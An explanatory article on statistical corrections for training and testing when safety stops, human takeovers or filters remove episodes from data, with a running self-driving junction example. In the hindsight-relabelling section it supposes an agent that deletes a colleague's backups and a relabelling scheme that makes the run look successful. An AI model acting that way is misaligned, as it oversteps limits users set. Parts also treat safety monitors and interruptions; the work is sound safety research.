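When a filter makes some kinds of episode rarer, developers can give the remaining episodes of those kinds more weight in training, as OpenAI did with its images for DALL·E 2. Statisticians call the general method inverse-probability weighting. It weights each retained episode by 1/k, where k is the probability of keeping that episode. According to *Combining Multiple Imputation and Inverse-Probability Weighting*, the aim is to rebalance the complete cases so that they represent the whole sample. Survey researchers use the same kind of weights when they sample some groups more heavily than others.

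The weights reverse the formula for deletion. Deletion multiplies the share of each situation and action by k(s,a), and a weight of 1/k(s,a) cancels that factor. For the 1,000 drives through the junction, the result is:

| Situation and action | Retained drives | Weight | Weighted total | Good endings, weighted | Good endings, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light traffic | 792 | 1.01 | 800 | 800 | 792 |
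| Dense traffic, car waits | 98 | 1.02 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| Dense traffic, car pushes in | 60 | 1.67 | 100 | 100 | 60 |

Dense traffic again makes up 20% of the total, and the car again pushes in on half of the dense drives. But all 100 weighted pushes end well, compared with 60 of the original 100. Pushes that ended in a safety stop were always discarded, so there are none to weight.

These weights also remove the caution that an imitator gains from deletion. It will push in on half of its dense drives, as the original car did, and its stops will rise from about 41 to 50 per 1,000 drives. Developers who want to correct only the mix of situations can instead weight each drive by 1/k(s). The 158 retained dense drives then count as 200, but the car still pushes in on 38% of them. Neither set of weights helps a planner, because the weighted data still contain no stops.

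### What the weights require

Reweighting works only if every kind of case has some chance of staying in the data, a condition called positivity, and if the flag doesn't depend on anything relevant that isn't recorded.

Reweighting can leave some bias if the log omits something that affected which episodes were retained, such as the other car's speed. That car kept its speed on half of the original pushes but on only 10 of the 60 retained ones. Weights based only on the traffic and the test car's action make those 10 pushes count as 17 out of 100. If the log also includes the other car's speed, their keep probability is 0.2, so each counts five times and together they count as 50 out of 100, as in the original data. In *Using inverse probability of censoring weighting to estimate hypothetical estimands*, a study of clinical trials, Xuan, Mt-Isa and colleagues (2025) point out that no statistical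 test can show whether the record includes every relevant cause.

Adding detail to the record makes it more likely to explain the flag, but makes positivity harder to satisfy. Including the other car's speed lowers the smallest keep probability from 0.6 to 0.2. If the developers also include the distance and the road surface, they might find combinations in which a safety stop ended every drive. Xuan and colleagues distinguish such structural gaps, which a larger sample cannot fill, from gaps that arise by chance in a small sample.

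Each kind of trigger tends to cause a different problem:

| Trigger | Can every kind of case stay in the data? | Does the record explain the flag? |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic safety stop | No, if a fixed rule always stops the car in the same situation | Usually, if the log includes everything the monitor measured |
| Human takeover | Often, because drivers differ and sometimes react late | Seldom fully, because drivers notice things the sensors miss |
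| Content filter | No, if the filter always removes the same text or image | Yes for an automatic filter, less so for human reviewers |

A fixed content filter keeps any particular text with probability 0 or 1, so every retained text would get a weight of 1 and reweighting would change nothing. Developers can instead estimate the keep probability for a broader category of text, but then they have to assume that the retained examples in that category resemble the removed ones.

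They can also guarantee positivity by keeping a random share of flagged episodes. If they keep one stopped drive in ten, about 4 of the 40 stopped pushes remain, and each counts ten times. The weighted data then contain the right number of stops on average, although an estimate based on four recordings is rough. This is not an option for illegal material.

### Weights for episodes that break off

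When episodes are truncated, the weights need to grow as an episode continues. Medical statisticians call these inverse probability of censoring weights. *Addressing treatment switching in the ALTA-1L trial with g-methods* describes a trial in which some patients in the control group switched to the new drug when their disease progressed. The analysis drops each of these patients at the time of the switch and gives more weight to similar patients who remain.

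For a truncated drive, let f₁, f₂ and so on be the chances of a flag at each step, given what has happened so far. The weight after t steps is:

1 / [(1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − f_t)]

A drive that completes 600 steps with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being stopped at each step gets a weight of only 1.8. A drive that completes ten steps with a 20% chance at each gets a weight of 9.3, so a few drives that narrowly avoided a stop can dominate the result.

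Analysts often limit extreme weights by multiplying each one by the overall chance of reaching that step. Xuan and colleagues found that this stabilisation usually makes estimates more precise, but it can add bias if the analysis makes a wrong assumption about how effects change over time. In their example, a treatment reduces the rate of harmful events only before the first of two visits, and half of the remaining control patients leave the trial before the second. With ordinary weights, an analysis that assumes a constant effect estimates the treated group's event rate at 0.646 times the control group's, the same as with complete data. With stabilised weights, the estimate is 0.608, which exaggerates the benefit because the period without an effect counts for less. A risk model that assumes the same danger throughout a drive could be biased in the same way.

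Censoring weights can be used to estimate what would have happened if nobody had intervened. *Prediction meets causal inference* explains how to use them to estimate a patient's untreated risk when doctors have started treatment in response to blood tests. The method assumes that, among patients with the same recorded history, whether a patient starts treatment is unrelated to their future risk without it.

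Safety drivers probably violate this assumption at the junction. Of the 50 pushes in front of a car that kept its speed, safety drivers stopped 40 and the other 10 ended well. Censoring weights let those 10 stand for all 50, which implies that the 40 stopped drives would also have ended well. But a competent safety driver stops the pushes that look most likely to end in a crash, so the 10 were probably the least dangerous.

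### When the record does not explain the flag

*Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured the error that unrecorded causes of dropout can produce. The paper estimated the value of a policy from simulated episodes, some of which broke off early. When the recorded past explained the dropouts, an unweighted estimate from 1,000 episodes was almost unbiased, with an average error of −0.03. When episodes were instead more likely to break off just before a high reward, the average error was −0.61, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 82% of the time. This was down from 90% with 500 episodes, because more data narrowed the intervals around the wrong value.

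Weighting reduced the error to −0.02, but it required a shadow variable. This is a recorded quantity that is related to the missing outcome but does not help predict whether the episode is interrupted once the outcome and the recorded situation are known. For a test car, it might be a radar reading that helps predict how close the other car will come but that the safety driver cannot see.

Wang and colleagues also removed parts of 4,490 complete hospital records of patients with sepsis, using a dropout rule they had chosen. The estimated value of the doctors' usual treatment was 1.08 with the complete records, 0.50 with the shortened records without weights, and 0.99 with the shortened records and weights. The confidence intervals overlapped heavily, but the estimates for three other treatment policies moved in the same direction.

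Sometimes only the reward is missing and the episode continues. Wei, Qu and Miao (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, use the next situation as the shadow variable and fill in the reward without any inverse weights. For example, suppose a chatbot's users rate only some answers. Among those who do, 80% of satisfied users continue the conversation, compared with 30% of dissatisfied ones. The method looks for two scores, one for continuing and one for leaving, that average 1 for satisfied users and 0 for dissatisfied ones:

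- 0.8 × (score for continuing) + 0.2 × (score for leaving) = 1
- 0.3 × (score for continuing) + 0.7 × (score for leaving) = 0

The solution is a score of 1.4 for continuing and −0.6 for leaving. If 44 of 100 users who gave no rating continued, their average score is 0.44 × 1.4 − 0.56 × 0.6 = 0.28, so about 28 of them were satisfied.

This method had the smallest error in Wei and colleagues' simulations, whether 20%, 40% or 80% of the rewards were missing. It still requires positivity, so some satisfied and some dissatisfied users must give ratings. It also needs a recorded next situation, which a drive that ends in a safety stop does not have.

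The economist James Heckman developed another correction in the 1970s. It has two steps:

1. Estimate each case's keep probability from recorded characteristics, using a model based on the normal distribution.
2. Estimate the outcome from the retained cases, with an added term that grows as the keep probability falls.

If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, φ its density and z the point at which Φ(z) = k, the added term is φ(z)/Φ(z). It is 0.64 for pushes, where k = 0.6, and 0.05 for waits, where k = 0.98. Suppose the outcome is the smallest gap between the two cars, which has a standard deviation of 2 metres and a correlation of 0.5 with the unrecorded reasons for keeping a drive. The average gap is then 0.64 metres wider on the retained pushes than on all pushes (0.5 × 2 × 0.64). On waits the difference is only 5 centimetres.

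The first step requires at least a log of the deleted drives. The method also assumes that the unrecorded influences on the flag and on the outcome jointly follow a normal distribution. To avoid relying on that assumption alone, analysts look for a variable that affects the flag but does not directly affect the outcome. If the company assigns safety drivers to shifts at random, a driver's strictness could be such a variable when the outcome is something other road users do before any takeover. If a fixed rule stops every drive in some situation, the estimate for that situation depends entirely on the assumed distribution.

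### When a human sometimes acts

Reweighting can also use drives in which a human sometimes took control to estimate how a machine would perform alone. This is a case of off-policy evaluation, which estimates the value of a target policy from data that a different policy, the behaviour policy, produced. At each step, the importance ratio is the probability of the recorded action under the target policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy.

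Suppose the test car chooses to push in on half of its dense drives, but the safety driver overrides 40% of those choices before the car moves and makes it wait. The car then pushes in on 30% of the dense drives and waits on 70%. The importance ratio is 0.5/0.3 = 1.67 for a push and 0.5/0.7 = 0.71 for a wait. An analyst who assumed that the car had chosen every action would use a ratio of 1 for both, and would wrongly attribute the safety driver's caution to the car.

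The log should therefore record the proposed action, the executed action and who chose it, as well as the car's movements. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (2025) treats the behaviour policy as a mixture of human and machine, in which the decision to intervene depends on both the situation and the machine's proposed action. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that when a safety layer replaces an action, methods that learn only from their current policy fit better with the proposed action, and off-policy methods with the executed one.

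Developers also need the probability of a takeover in each situation, which they can't learn from a single drive. They know it if the takeovers were random spot checks at a set rate. Otherwise they have to estimate it from many similar drives, and any gaps in the record of what the driver saw limit the estimate's accuracy. If the human always overrides the machine in some situation, developers can't calculate a ratio for the machine's own choice. Lecture slides from McGill University (2022) call this requirement coverage: the behaviour policy must sometimes take every action that the target policy might take.

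Robot-learning researchers often weight takeover data to emphasise the human corrections rather than to restore the original mix of situations. Mandlekar and colleagues use balanced sampling, so if human steps are 10% of the data, each one counts nine times as much as a robot step. Penalties can also replace weights. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a method called RLIF, which gives a negative reward when a human starts to intervene, so that the robot can learn even if the human's corrections are poor.

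### Why long episodes are difficult

For an episode with several decisions, the weight is the product of all their importance ratios. At the junction, the ratio is 1.67 on 30% of the dense drives and 0.71 on the other 70%. Its average is 1 and its average square is 1.19. With each further junction of this kind, the average squared weight grows by another factor of 1.19, so a few drives count for more and more of the total. A common rule of thumb divides the number of drives by this average square to find how many equally weighted drives would be as informative:

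| Dense junctions per drive | Informative value of 1,000 drives |
|---|---|
| 1 | 840 drives |
| 10 | 175 drives |
| 20 | 31 drives |
| 40 | 1 drive |

Jiang and Li (2015) note in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that the variance of reweighted estimates easily grows exponentially with episode length. One partial remedy is to weight each reward only by the ratios up to that step, because later actions cannot affect it. Another is self-normalisation, which divides the weighted total by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes. This introduces a small bias that disappears as the data grow, but usually makes the estimate much more stable.

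A doubly robust estimator combines the weights with a model of the outcomes. For a single decision it is:

model's average for the target policy + importance ratio × (recorded outcome − model's prediction)

Suppose a model predicts that the car will cross the junction in 20 seconds if it pushes in and 30 if it waits, and its average prediction for the machine alone is 25 seconds. One recorded push took 22 seconds and one recorded wait took 29. Weighting alone turns these into estimates of 36.7 and 20.7 seconds. The doubly robust estimates are 28.3 and 24.3 seconds, which are much closer together because the weights multiply only the model's errors.

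For longer episodes, Jiang and Li apply the same correction at every step, working backward from the last. The method is called doubly robust because, with enough data, its estimate is correct if either the ratios or the outcome model is correct. However, deletion can make both wrong in the same way. The retained drives include no push that ended in a stop, so the outcome model has no such example to learn from, and no importance ratio can add one. Both will then make pushing in look safe.

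### When the behaviour policy keeps changing

An operator may interrupt a system more reliably as training continues, which changes the behaviour policy from episode to episode. Armstrong analyses reweighting under such changes. In one example, the agent chooses between an action with reward −1 and an action with reward −3. The target policy chooses each action half of the time, so its average reward is −2. In episode n, however, the agent follows the target policy with probability 1/(n log n), and otherwise takes the action with reward −3.

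The action with the smaller penalty still recurs infinitely often, but with an enormous weight each time. If it occurs in the millionth episode, that episode has a weight of about 13.8 million, while each of the others has a weight of about 0.5. Ignoring any earlier occurrences, the ordinary estimate jumps to about −15 and the self-normalised one to −1.07. Neither estimate converges to −2.

Armstrong also proves that both methods find the correct values if the agent follows the target policy with probability 1/log(n), provided that policy can reach every situation and action. Any fixed minimum probability, however small, also suffices. The 1/log(n) schedule resembles the slow schedule that Orseau and Armstrong use for interruptions.

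The proof requires the agent to decide independently in each situation whether to depart from the target policy. In another of Armstrong's examples, the agent departs from it at exactly one of two points in every episode, each equally likely. It never experiences an episode without a departure, so it gives the same value to an action that can lead to two rewards and an action that can lead to only one. Human takeovers could leave a similar gap in the data. If a safety driver always took over at exactly one of two junctions, no recording would show the car driving itself through both.

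### Actions that never appear in the data

In *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) studied what happens when the behaviour policy never takes some available actions. Their setting is a single decision, such as which film to recommend. An importance-weighted estimate adds nothing for an action without data, which amounts to assuming its reward is zero.

The effect of this assumption depends on the reward scale. If rewards run from 0 to 1, zero is the worst possible result, so the learner avoids unknown actions. If they run from −1 to 0, zero is the best possible result. In an example from Sachdeva and colleagues, a good policy has an average reward of −0.1 and a bad one has −0.7. If the bad policy takes unsupported actions 60% of the time, each with a reward of −1, the estimate leaves out a loss of 0.6. Both policies then appear to average −0.1, however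 much data there is. When the researchers shifted the rewards in one experiment from the first scale to the second, ordinary importance weighting performed much worse.

They compared three remedies on image classification and credit-card data:

- **Restricting the actions** forbids everything without data. It performed poorly, probably because it often ruled out the best action.
- **Filling in the rewards** uses either the worst possible value or a model's prediction. The predictions usually did better, but they deteriorated when the researchers gave the model fewer input features.
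- **Restricting the policies** allows only policies that seldom choose unsupported actions. It performed well on both datasets and needed no outcome model, so the researchers recommend it.

To apply the last remedy, developers need to know what share of a policy's choices would be for unsupported actions. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that this share and the average importance weight add up to 1. If the average weight is 0.7, about 30% of the policy's choices are for actions missing from the data.

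This check detects missing actions but not missing outcomes. At the junction, all 50 stops were discarded, but the weights of the 950 retained drives still add up to exactly 1,000, so the check doesn't detect the loss. The retained data contains many examples of pushing in, but none that ended badly.

*Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) proposes trying out the unsupported actions and using logged data for the rest. The method finds the best policy with as few live trials as possible. Live trials are reasonable for film recommendations, but if an action has no data because a safety system always prevents it, trying it would mean switching that system off.

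### Bounds on the harm

Developers who cannot estimate a risk may still be able to put bounds on it. Suppose they want to know how often pushing in would cause harm if nobody ever stopped the car. Of the 100 pushes, 60 ended well and 40 ended in a stop. The harm rate could be anywhere from 0%, if every stop was a false alarm, to 40%, if every stop prevented harm. For waiting, the same reasoning gives a range of 0% to 2%.

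More drives of the same kind would reduce only the chance error in the upper limit, which is about ten percentage points either way with 100 pushes. The range for pushing in would not narrow, because the stops would still hide the same share of endings.

Estimates based only on the retained drives all give a harm rate of 0%, the bottom of the range, whether they weight those drives or use a model to predict outcomes from them. Assuming that every stopped push would have ended in harm gives 40%. If pushing in saves ten seconds and a harmful ending is as bad as an hour's delay, pushing in is worthwhile only if it raises the harm rate by less than 0.28 percentage points. The range includes values on both sides of that limit, so a cautious developer would make the car wait.

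Information about individual stops can narrow the range. If reviewers established that 15 of the 40 stops were needless and that 10 prevented a collision, the harm rate would lie between 10% and 25%. Reviewers would need the recordings to establish this. Even the original range requires a count of the stops. Without one, the developers would know that 60 pushes ended well, but not whether the car had tried to push in 60 times or 600. If it had tried 600 times, the upper limit would be 90%.

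## Supplying the missing episodes by simulation and relabelling

Reweighting doesn't show how the 40 stopped pushes would have ended. Developers who still have the recordings can try to work out what would have happened on each drive if nobody had intervened.

### Continuing one stopped drive

Statisticians call this a counterfactual question. It concerns one particular drive, whereas an ordinary prediction describes what usually follows an action. The computer scientist Judea Pearl set out a three-step method for answering such questions. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) apply it to recorded drives in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*

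In one example, a safety driver stopped a push. The recording continues, and 2.5 seconds after the stop the other car crosses the test car's intended path at a steady 10 metres per second.

1. Infer the hidden conditions from the record. The other car must have been 25 metres from the crossing point at the moment of the stop.
2. Change the action. In place of the safety driver's braking, the test car follows its own plan, which puts it in the other car's way from 1.5 to 3 seconds after that moment.
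3. Replay the scene. The other car arrives at 2.5 seconds, so the two collide unless its driver reacts.

If the other car can brake at 6 metres per second squared, the result depends on when its driver starts to brake:

| Other driver starts to brake | Result |
|---|---|
| Never | Collision at 10 metres per second |
| After 1.8 seconds | Collision at 4 metres per second |
| After 1 second | The other car stops 6.7 metres short |

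We can't tell from the record which row is right, because the other driver had no reason to brake once the safety driver stopped. But we can narrow the possibilities using what happened after the stop, which would be lost if the recording were truncated there.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether driving world models can predict what would have happened if a car had driven differently. They ran 186 scenes in the CARLA simulator, such as one in which a car emerges from a side street, then reran each with the test car accelerating or braking to get the true alternative outcome. Two world models, Vista and DrivingWorld, received the first 1.5 seconds and the test car's new path, and generated the next second of video. The score is 0 if the video resembles a run in which the event never happened, and 1 if it matches the true alternative.

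The models scored between 0.24 and 0.38, depending on the model and the method of comparing images. Their videos often left out the emerging car because the first 1.5 seconds showed no sign of it. When the researchers copied what the original recording showed into the new camera view and had the models fill in only the rest, the scores rose to between 0.64 and 0.70. This improvement is unsurprising because the method supplies part of the answer. The low scores without the copied footage are more informative, since developers have described such models as capable of counterfactual prediction.

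In these tests, the other road users followed a fixed script. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is justified because the tests cover a short time and people need about a second to react, but questions about a safety stop usually concern a longer period.

### Simulating past a takeover

Waymo, a self-driving car company, has used simulation to continue its test drives past the moment when a human operator took over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles with a trained operator on board and 65,000 miles without one. After each takeover, Waymo started the car's software from the car's last position and speed, let it drive on in simulation, and checked whether the simulated car overlapped with the recorded positions of other road users.

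An overlap does not prove that the cars would have collided. In one example from Schwall and colleagues, the car starts to slow for a pedestrian on the pavement, and the operator takes over and speeds up again. The driver behind never had to brake, so if the simulation simply replays that driver's recorded path, they run into the slower simulated car. For every overlap, Schwall and colleagues therefore replaced the recorded path with a model of how a person would brake or swerve after a realistic delay.

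More than 99.9% of the takeovers led to no simulated contact. The rest produced 29 simulated contacts, which implies more than 29,000 takeovers. The cars also had 18 actual contacts. Five of the eight most severe events were simulated, so deleting every takeover would remove most of the evidence about serious conflicts, along with tens of thousands of recordings with no simulated contact. These figures depend on Waymo's model of human reactions, which gives a single response to each situation. The table above shows how much a difference of less than a second can matter.

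Developers can also train on such continuations, but they have to decide how the other road users behave. If the road users only repeat their recorded movements, they ignore whatever the car now does differently. *Lao Siji* (2026) adapts the driving system openpilot to reconstructed scenes. In 31 of its 35 collisions with known timing, the car was ahead of the human driver's schedule, by a median of two seconds. Replayed traffic cannot make room for a car that arrives early, although the system's own speed rules may also have contributed. If the road users react freely, the cyclist who caused the takeover may wait, and the simulation then no longer contains the situation that led to it.

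Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DRARL*, combine log replay with reactive behaviour. Their method looks for the moment when a road user first did something very unlikely given the car's earlier training. It replays the log up to that point and then switches to reactive behaviour, either at once or after the hazard has played out. They rebuilt 200 takeovers of robotaxis in Chinese cities, trained on fewer than 5% of them and tested on all 200. The table gives the share of tests in which the car collided or got stuck.

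| Traffic in training | Person crosses: collided | Person crosses: stuck | Car cuts in: collided | Car cuts in: stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 45% | 0% | 42% | 0% |
| Switch at a random moment | 12% | 39% | 35% | 15% |
| Switch at the unexpected behaviour | 0% | 18% | 6% | 13% |

The improvement was partly a trade-off, with some cars never getting through. Starting the simulation at the takeover brought almost no benefit, because the car had made its mistake earlier. For this kind of training, developers most need to keep the steps before the flag.

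### Thirteen futures from one moment

A simulator can also run the same scene with many different actions. Khanzada, Sridhar and Kwon (2026) built a dataset this way in CARLA for *BranchDrive*. An expert program first drives a route, and the researchers mark the moment just before it responds to a hazard. They rerun the route twelve times, making the car accelerate, brake, steer left or steer right at that moment, each at three strengths. After 2.5 seconds the expert takes over again. Each of the 606 decision points therefore has thirteen recorded futures, and researchers can compare the actions without importance weights.

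A model that received both the recent driving and the proposed action predicted the car's path with an average error of 2.2 metres. The error was 4.9 metres with only the action and 4.2 metres with only the recent driving. The researchers then used the predictions to pick an action at each test point, and scored the real outcomes for distance from others, progress and comfort. The expert's own actions scored 0.536, the model's choices 0.570 and the best of the thirteen 0.611.

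The chosen actions also brought the car 3.3 centimetres closer to others on average, which failed a safety condition the researchers had set in advance. They tried adding a margin for prediction errors, but the margin had to be 7.5 metres to cover nearly all errors, and that ruled out every alternative to the expert's action. The dataset supports useful rankings, but the predictions were not precise enough to certify any departure from the expert's action as safe.

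The futures can be validly compared only if the reruns match until the decision point. CARLA cannot restore a saved moment exactly in this set-up, so the researchers replayed each route from its start and discarded reruns that drifted too far. This and other quality checks reduced 2,467 candidate decision points to 606, and 38 types of scenario to nine. The dataset meant to supply missing outcomes is therefore itself a selected sample, and the researchers warn that it may underrepresent situations in which the expert itself failed. Because the expert always recovers control, the dataset would also understate the harm when no one recovers control of the car.

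### Simulators that inherit the bias

The driving simulator CARLA calculates collisions from programmed physics, so deleting recordings does not remove collisions from its simulations. But a world model trained only on the retained drives would probably predict that all 40 stopped pushes would have ended well, and developers might then conclude that every stop had been a false alarm.

Some developers therefore add failures from outside the recordings. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* used accident videos for its world model, and *ReSim* (2025) combines safe human driving with dangerous driving from a simulator. *SAFER* (2026) used half-trained agents and scripted disturbances to cause failures in the CARLA simulator, and an expert program labelled every situation reached. The resulting model predicted recorded collisions and raised no false alarms on collision-free drives.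 Those tests also took place in CARLA, so they do not show whether staged failures resemble the ones that safety drivers prevent on real roads.

### New situations from old recordings

Developers can create new situations without a full simulator by altering the recordings they have. An early example is *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018). The training data held 30 million examples of good human driving, about 60 days' worth, but a model that only imitated this driving still got stuck behind parked cars or hit them. The data contained no collisions and few recoveries from mistakes.

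The researchers took recorded paths, shifted the midpoint by up to half a metre in either direction, turned the car there by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth curve back to the original end point. The model could then learn to return to its lane. Some of the altered paths hit other cars or left the road. The researchers kept these on purpose and added a penalty for any overlap between the car's predicted position and other objects. To stop the model from learning to swerve, they gave the altered examples a tenth of the normal weight.

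Shifting the test car in a recording works if the fitted curve is a sensible way back to the original path and other road users would have behaved the same with the car half a metre to the side. Both assumptions are reasonable for small shifts. But the altered recording still contains the original traffic, so it cannot add a cyclist or an approaching car that the retained drives lack.

Pitis, Creager and Garg (2020), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics*, offer a way to change the traffic too. Their method, CoDA, takes two recordings and swaps parts that do not affect each other at that moment. On a billiard table, for instance, it can combine one ball's path from one shot with another ball's path from a second shot, as long as the balls don't touch. It rejects a swap if the parts interacted in either original or would interact in the new combination. With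 n recordings of m independent parts, it can produce up to nᵐ combinations. In the researchers' tests, agents using CoDA needed less real experience to learn.

During the first second at the junction, the other driver responds to a queue ahead and not to the test car, so a push from one drive can validly be combined with an approaching car from another. The other car kept its speed on only 17% of the retained pushes. If the developers pair the pushes with the cars from all 158 retained dense drives, that share rises to 37%, because 59 of those cars kept their speed. If they use only cars from drives on which the test car waited, the share returns to the original 50%, but to choose those drives they would have to know that few of them had been deleted. Pitis and colleagues similarly caution that a poor choice of what to combine can introduce selection bias.

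CoDA can restore the approach to a dangerous moment but not the collision or near miss. Once the two cars come close enough to affect each other, their movements are no longer independent and the method must reject the swap.

### Giving a failed run a goal it reached

In another kind of repair, developers keep the recorded actions and change the task. Hindsight experience replay, a technique from robotics, treats an attempt that missed its target as a successful attempt to reach the place where it ended up. Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, applies this to language-model agents. The pipeline has four stages:

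1. A detector classifies each failure and rejects runs with nothing worth recovering or with major errors, such as invented observations.
2. A language model lists what the run achieved, using only the recorded observations.
3. A second step writes a new request that the run would satisfy, and a different language model checks it. The pipeline makes up to three attempts.
4. The run and its new request become training examples, both for imitation and for teaching the model that the run fits the new request better than the old one.

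Ding used 3,000 failed and 500 successful runs from WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, and 5,000 failed and 2,000 successful runs from ToolBench, which tests the use of online services. The pipeline accepted about three-quarters of the failures. The table gives the share of new tasks that Qwen2.5-7B completed.

| Training data | WebArena | ToolBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2% | 44.6% |
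| Failed runs with their original requests | 13.9% | 54.8% |
| Successful runs only | 17.8% | 61.2% |
| Successful runs and relabelled failures | 26.5% | 72.6% |

Three other models gained 7.6 to 10.7 points over training on successes alone. Accurate requests do not explain the entire gain. When Ding attached random requests to the failed runs, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 20.4% on WebArena, 2.6 points more than with successes only.

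Human reviewers judged 5.9% of the new labels wrong (about 10 of 169) when one language model had checked them, and 2.9% (about 4 of 137) when two had. The reviewers checked whether the run was a correct and complete demonstration of the new request, and even that can be hard to judge. In one published example, a user wants the open issues in a software project that nobody has updated for 30 days. The agent finds 11 open issues, narrows them to the 8 recent ones and reports that none is old. The new request asks for all open issues, and both models accepted it because all 11 appear in the run, even though the agent's final answer covers only 8.

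A more serious problem for flagged runs is that the new request can drop a condition the agent broke. In another of Ding's examples, the user wanted a restaurant with a Michelin star that was open late. The agent found one that met neither condition, so the new request leaves both out. That is harmless for a restaurant, but suppose a user asks an agent to free up disk space without deleting anyone's files, and a monitor stops the agent after it deletes a colleague's backups. Under the new request "free up disk space", the run is a success, and a model that imitates it learns to delete backups when given an ordinary request. Ding's scheme counts broken conditions as minor errors, and they make up 31% of the WebArena failures. For runs that a safety monitor flagged, developers would need a separate check that every action was acceptable, whatever the goal.

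Relabelling episodes by their results also favours actions that succeeded by luck. *Universal Value Density Estimation for Imitation Learning and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) illustrates this with an agent that random disturbances can push off a cliff. The agent never learns from its falls, underestimates their probability and takes a shorter, riskier path. *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that hindsight replay can overestimate the value of actions with random results.

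The same thing would happen at the junction. If the 60 completed pushes are labelled with the goal "reach the far side" and the 40 stopped ones with the goal "stop in the middle", every push towards the far side succeeds, just as if the stopped pushes had been deleted. *USHER* (2022) corrected this bias with importance weights and achieved higher success rates in several random environments. Developers could also keep a copy of each stopped push under its original goal, so that 40 of the 100 pushes towards the far side are still recorded as failures.

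### Failures in the context and failures in training

Another reason to remove failures from an agent's records is that the agent rereads its earlier actions and their results as it works, and this text (its context) influences what it does next. Wang, An and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *The Cost of Failure* using ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Qwen3-8B completed 40.1% of tasks when its context contained no failed actions, but 6.7% when failed actions made up at least 40% of the text.

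That comparison alone proves little, because hard tasks cause more failures. The researchers therefore paused runs partway and inserted failed actions with their error messages, without changing the situation or the number of actions left. As a control, they inserted neutral text of the same length.

| Inserted turns | Failed actions | Neutral text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.3 to −4.7 points | −0.9 to −2.3 points |
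| 2 | −5.7 to −6.0 points | −3.0 to −3.8 points |
| 3 | −8.2 to −8.8 points | −5.6 to −5.9 points |

With three turns, most of the loss came from the added length. The failures themselves lowered success by another 1.9 to 3.8 points across the matched comparisons. Removing one existing failure from the context raised success by 2.0 to 2.5 points, though this also includes the effect of shortening the text.

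This is evidence for cleaning up what an agent reads while it acts, but not for deleting failed runs from training, where they can help the model learn to fail less often. The same researchers did train on failed runs. They gave each run a second score, the share of its tool calls that worked, and compared it with the scores of other attempts at the same task. When they added this to the usual reward for success, Qwen3-8B completed 41.2% of the ALFWorld tasks, compared with 31.2% when only success counted, and the share of failure text in its context fell from 8.7% to 2.8%. If they had first removed every run with a failed call, all the remaining runs that used tools would have had a perfect second score, and the model could not have learned from differences in that score.

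## How filtered tests hide the bias, and how to detect it

Developers can tell whether a repair has worked only if their test set includes the kinds of episodes missing from the training data. If a team filters its data before splitting off a test set, the filter removes the flagged episodes from both sets.

Suppose we test two predictors of safety stops on the 1,000 drives through the junction. One learned from retained data and gives every drive a zero chance of a stop. The other gives the true chances, which are 40% for a push, 2% for a wait and 1% in light traffic. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted chance and the result, counting a stop as 1 and a clean ending as 0. Lower scores are better.

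| Predictor | 950 retained drives | All 1,000 drives |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicts zero risk | 0 | 0.050 |
| Predicts the true risks | 0.010 | 0.034 |

The filtered test gives the wrong predictor a perfect score and the correct one a lower score, because the correct one's warnings look like false alarms. More test drives would not help, because the rule removes every stop from them too. The usual check for overfitting, which compares a model's scores on training and test data, would also miss the problem, because the wrong predictor scores perfectly on both.

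### When a decision hides the outcome

Even an unfiltered test has a gap, because a safety stop prevents anyone from seeing how the drive would have ended. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) studied this situation, in which a human decision determines which outcomes are seen, in *The Selective Labels Problem*. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases them, and the released defendants are not a random sample. Medical researchers have long called a similar problem verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on diagnosing heart disease, explains that estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong if only selected patients have the definitive examination.

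Missing outcomes affect some comparisons more than others. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls working with a microlending company. When the AI system would have refused a loan that an officer had approved, the repayment record showed which of them was right. But if the officer had refused a loan that the system would have approved, there was no repayment record to check.

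The same applies to a new safety monitor tested on old drives. If the monitor would have stopped a drive that the safety driver allowed to continue, the recording shows how that drive ended, but if it would have continued a drive that the safety driver stopped, nobody knows what would have happened. Deleting the stopped drives also removes the evidence that the monitor and the driver disagreed, so a monitor that never stops the car has no false alarms and no missed dangers on the retained drives.

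Lakkaraju and colleagues' remedy, called contraction, uses differences in leniency between decision-makers. Suppose two judges each receive 100 similar cases, and one releases 90 defendants while the other releases 70. Researchers use the model to rank the 90 defendants released by the lenient judge, then treat the 20 with the highest predicted risk as detained. The outcomes of the other 70 are known, so researchers can compare their failure rate with that of the 70 released by the stricter judge. The method cannot test a model that would release someone the lenient judge detained.

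A company could do something similar with safety drivers who differ in patience, if it assigned them to shifts at random. In *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025) used such differences among New York City bail judges, who are assigned almost at random, to correct for the missing outcomes. The correction made their algorithms' predictions of misconduct more accurate.

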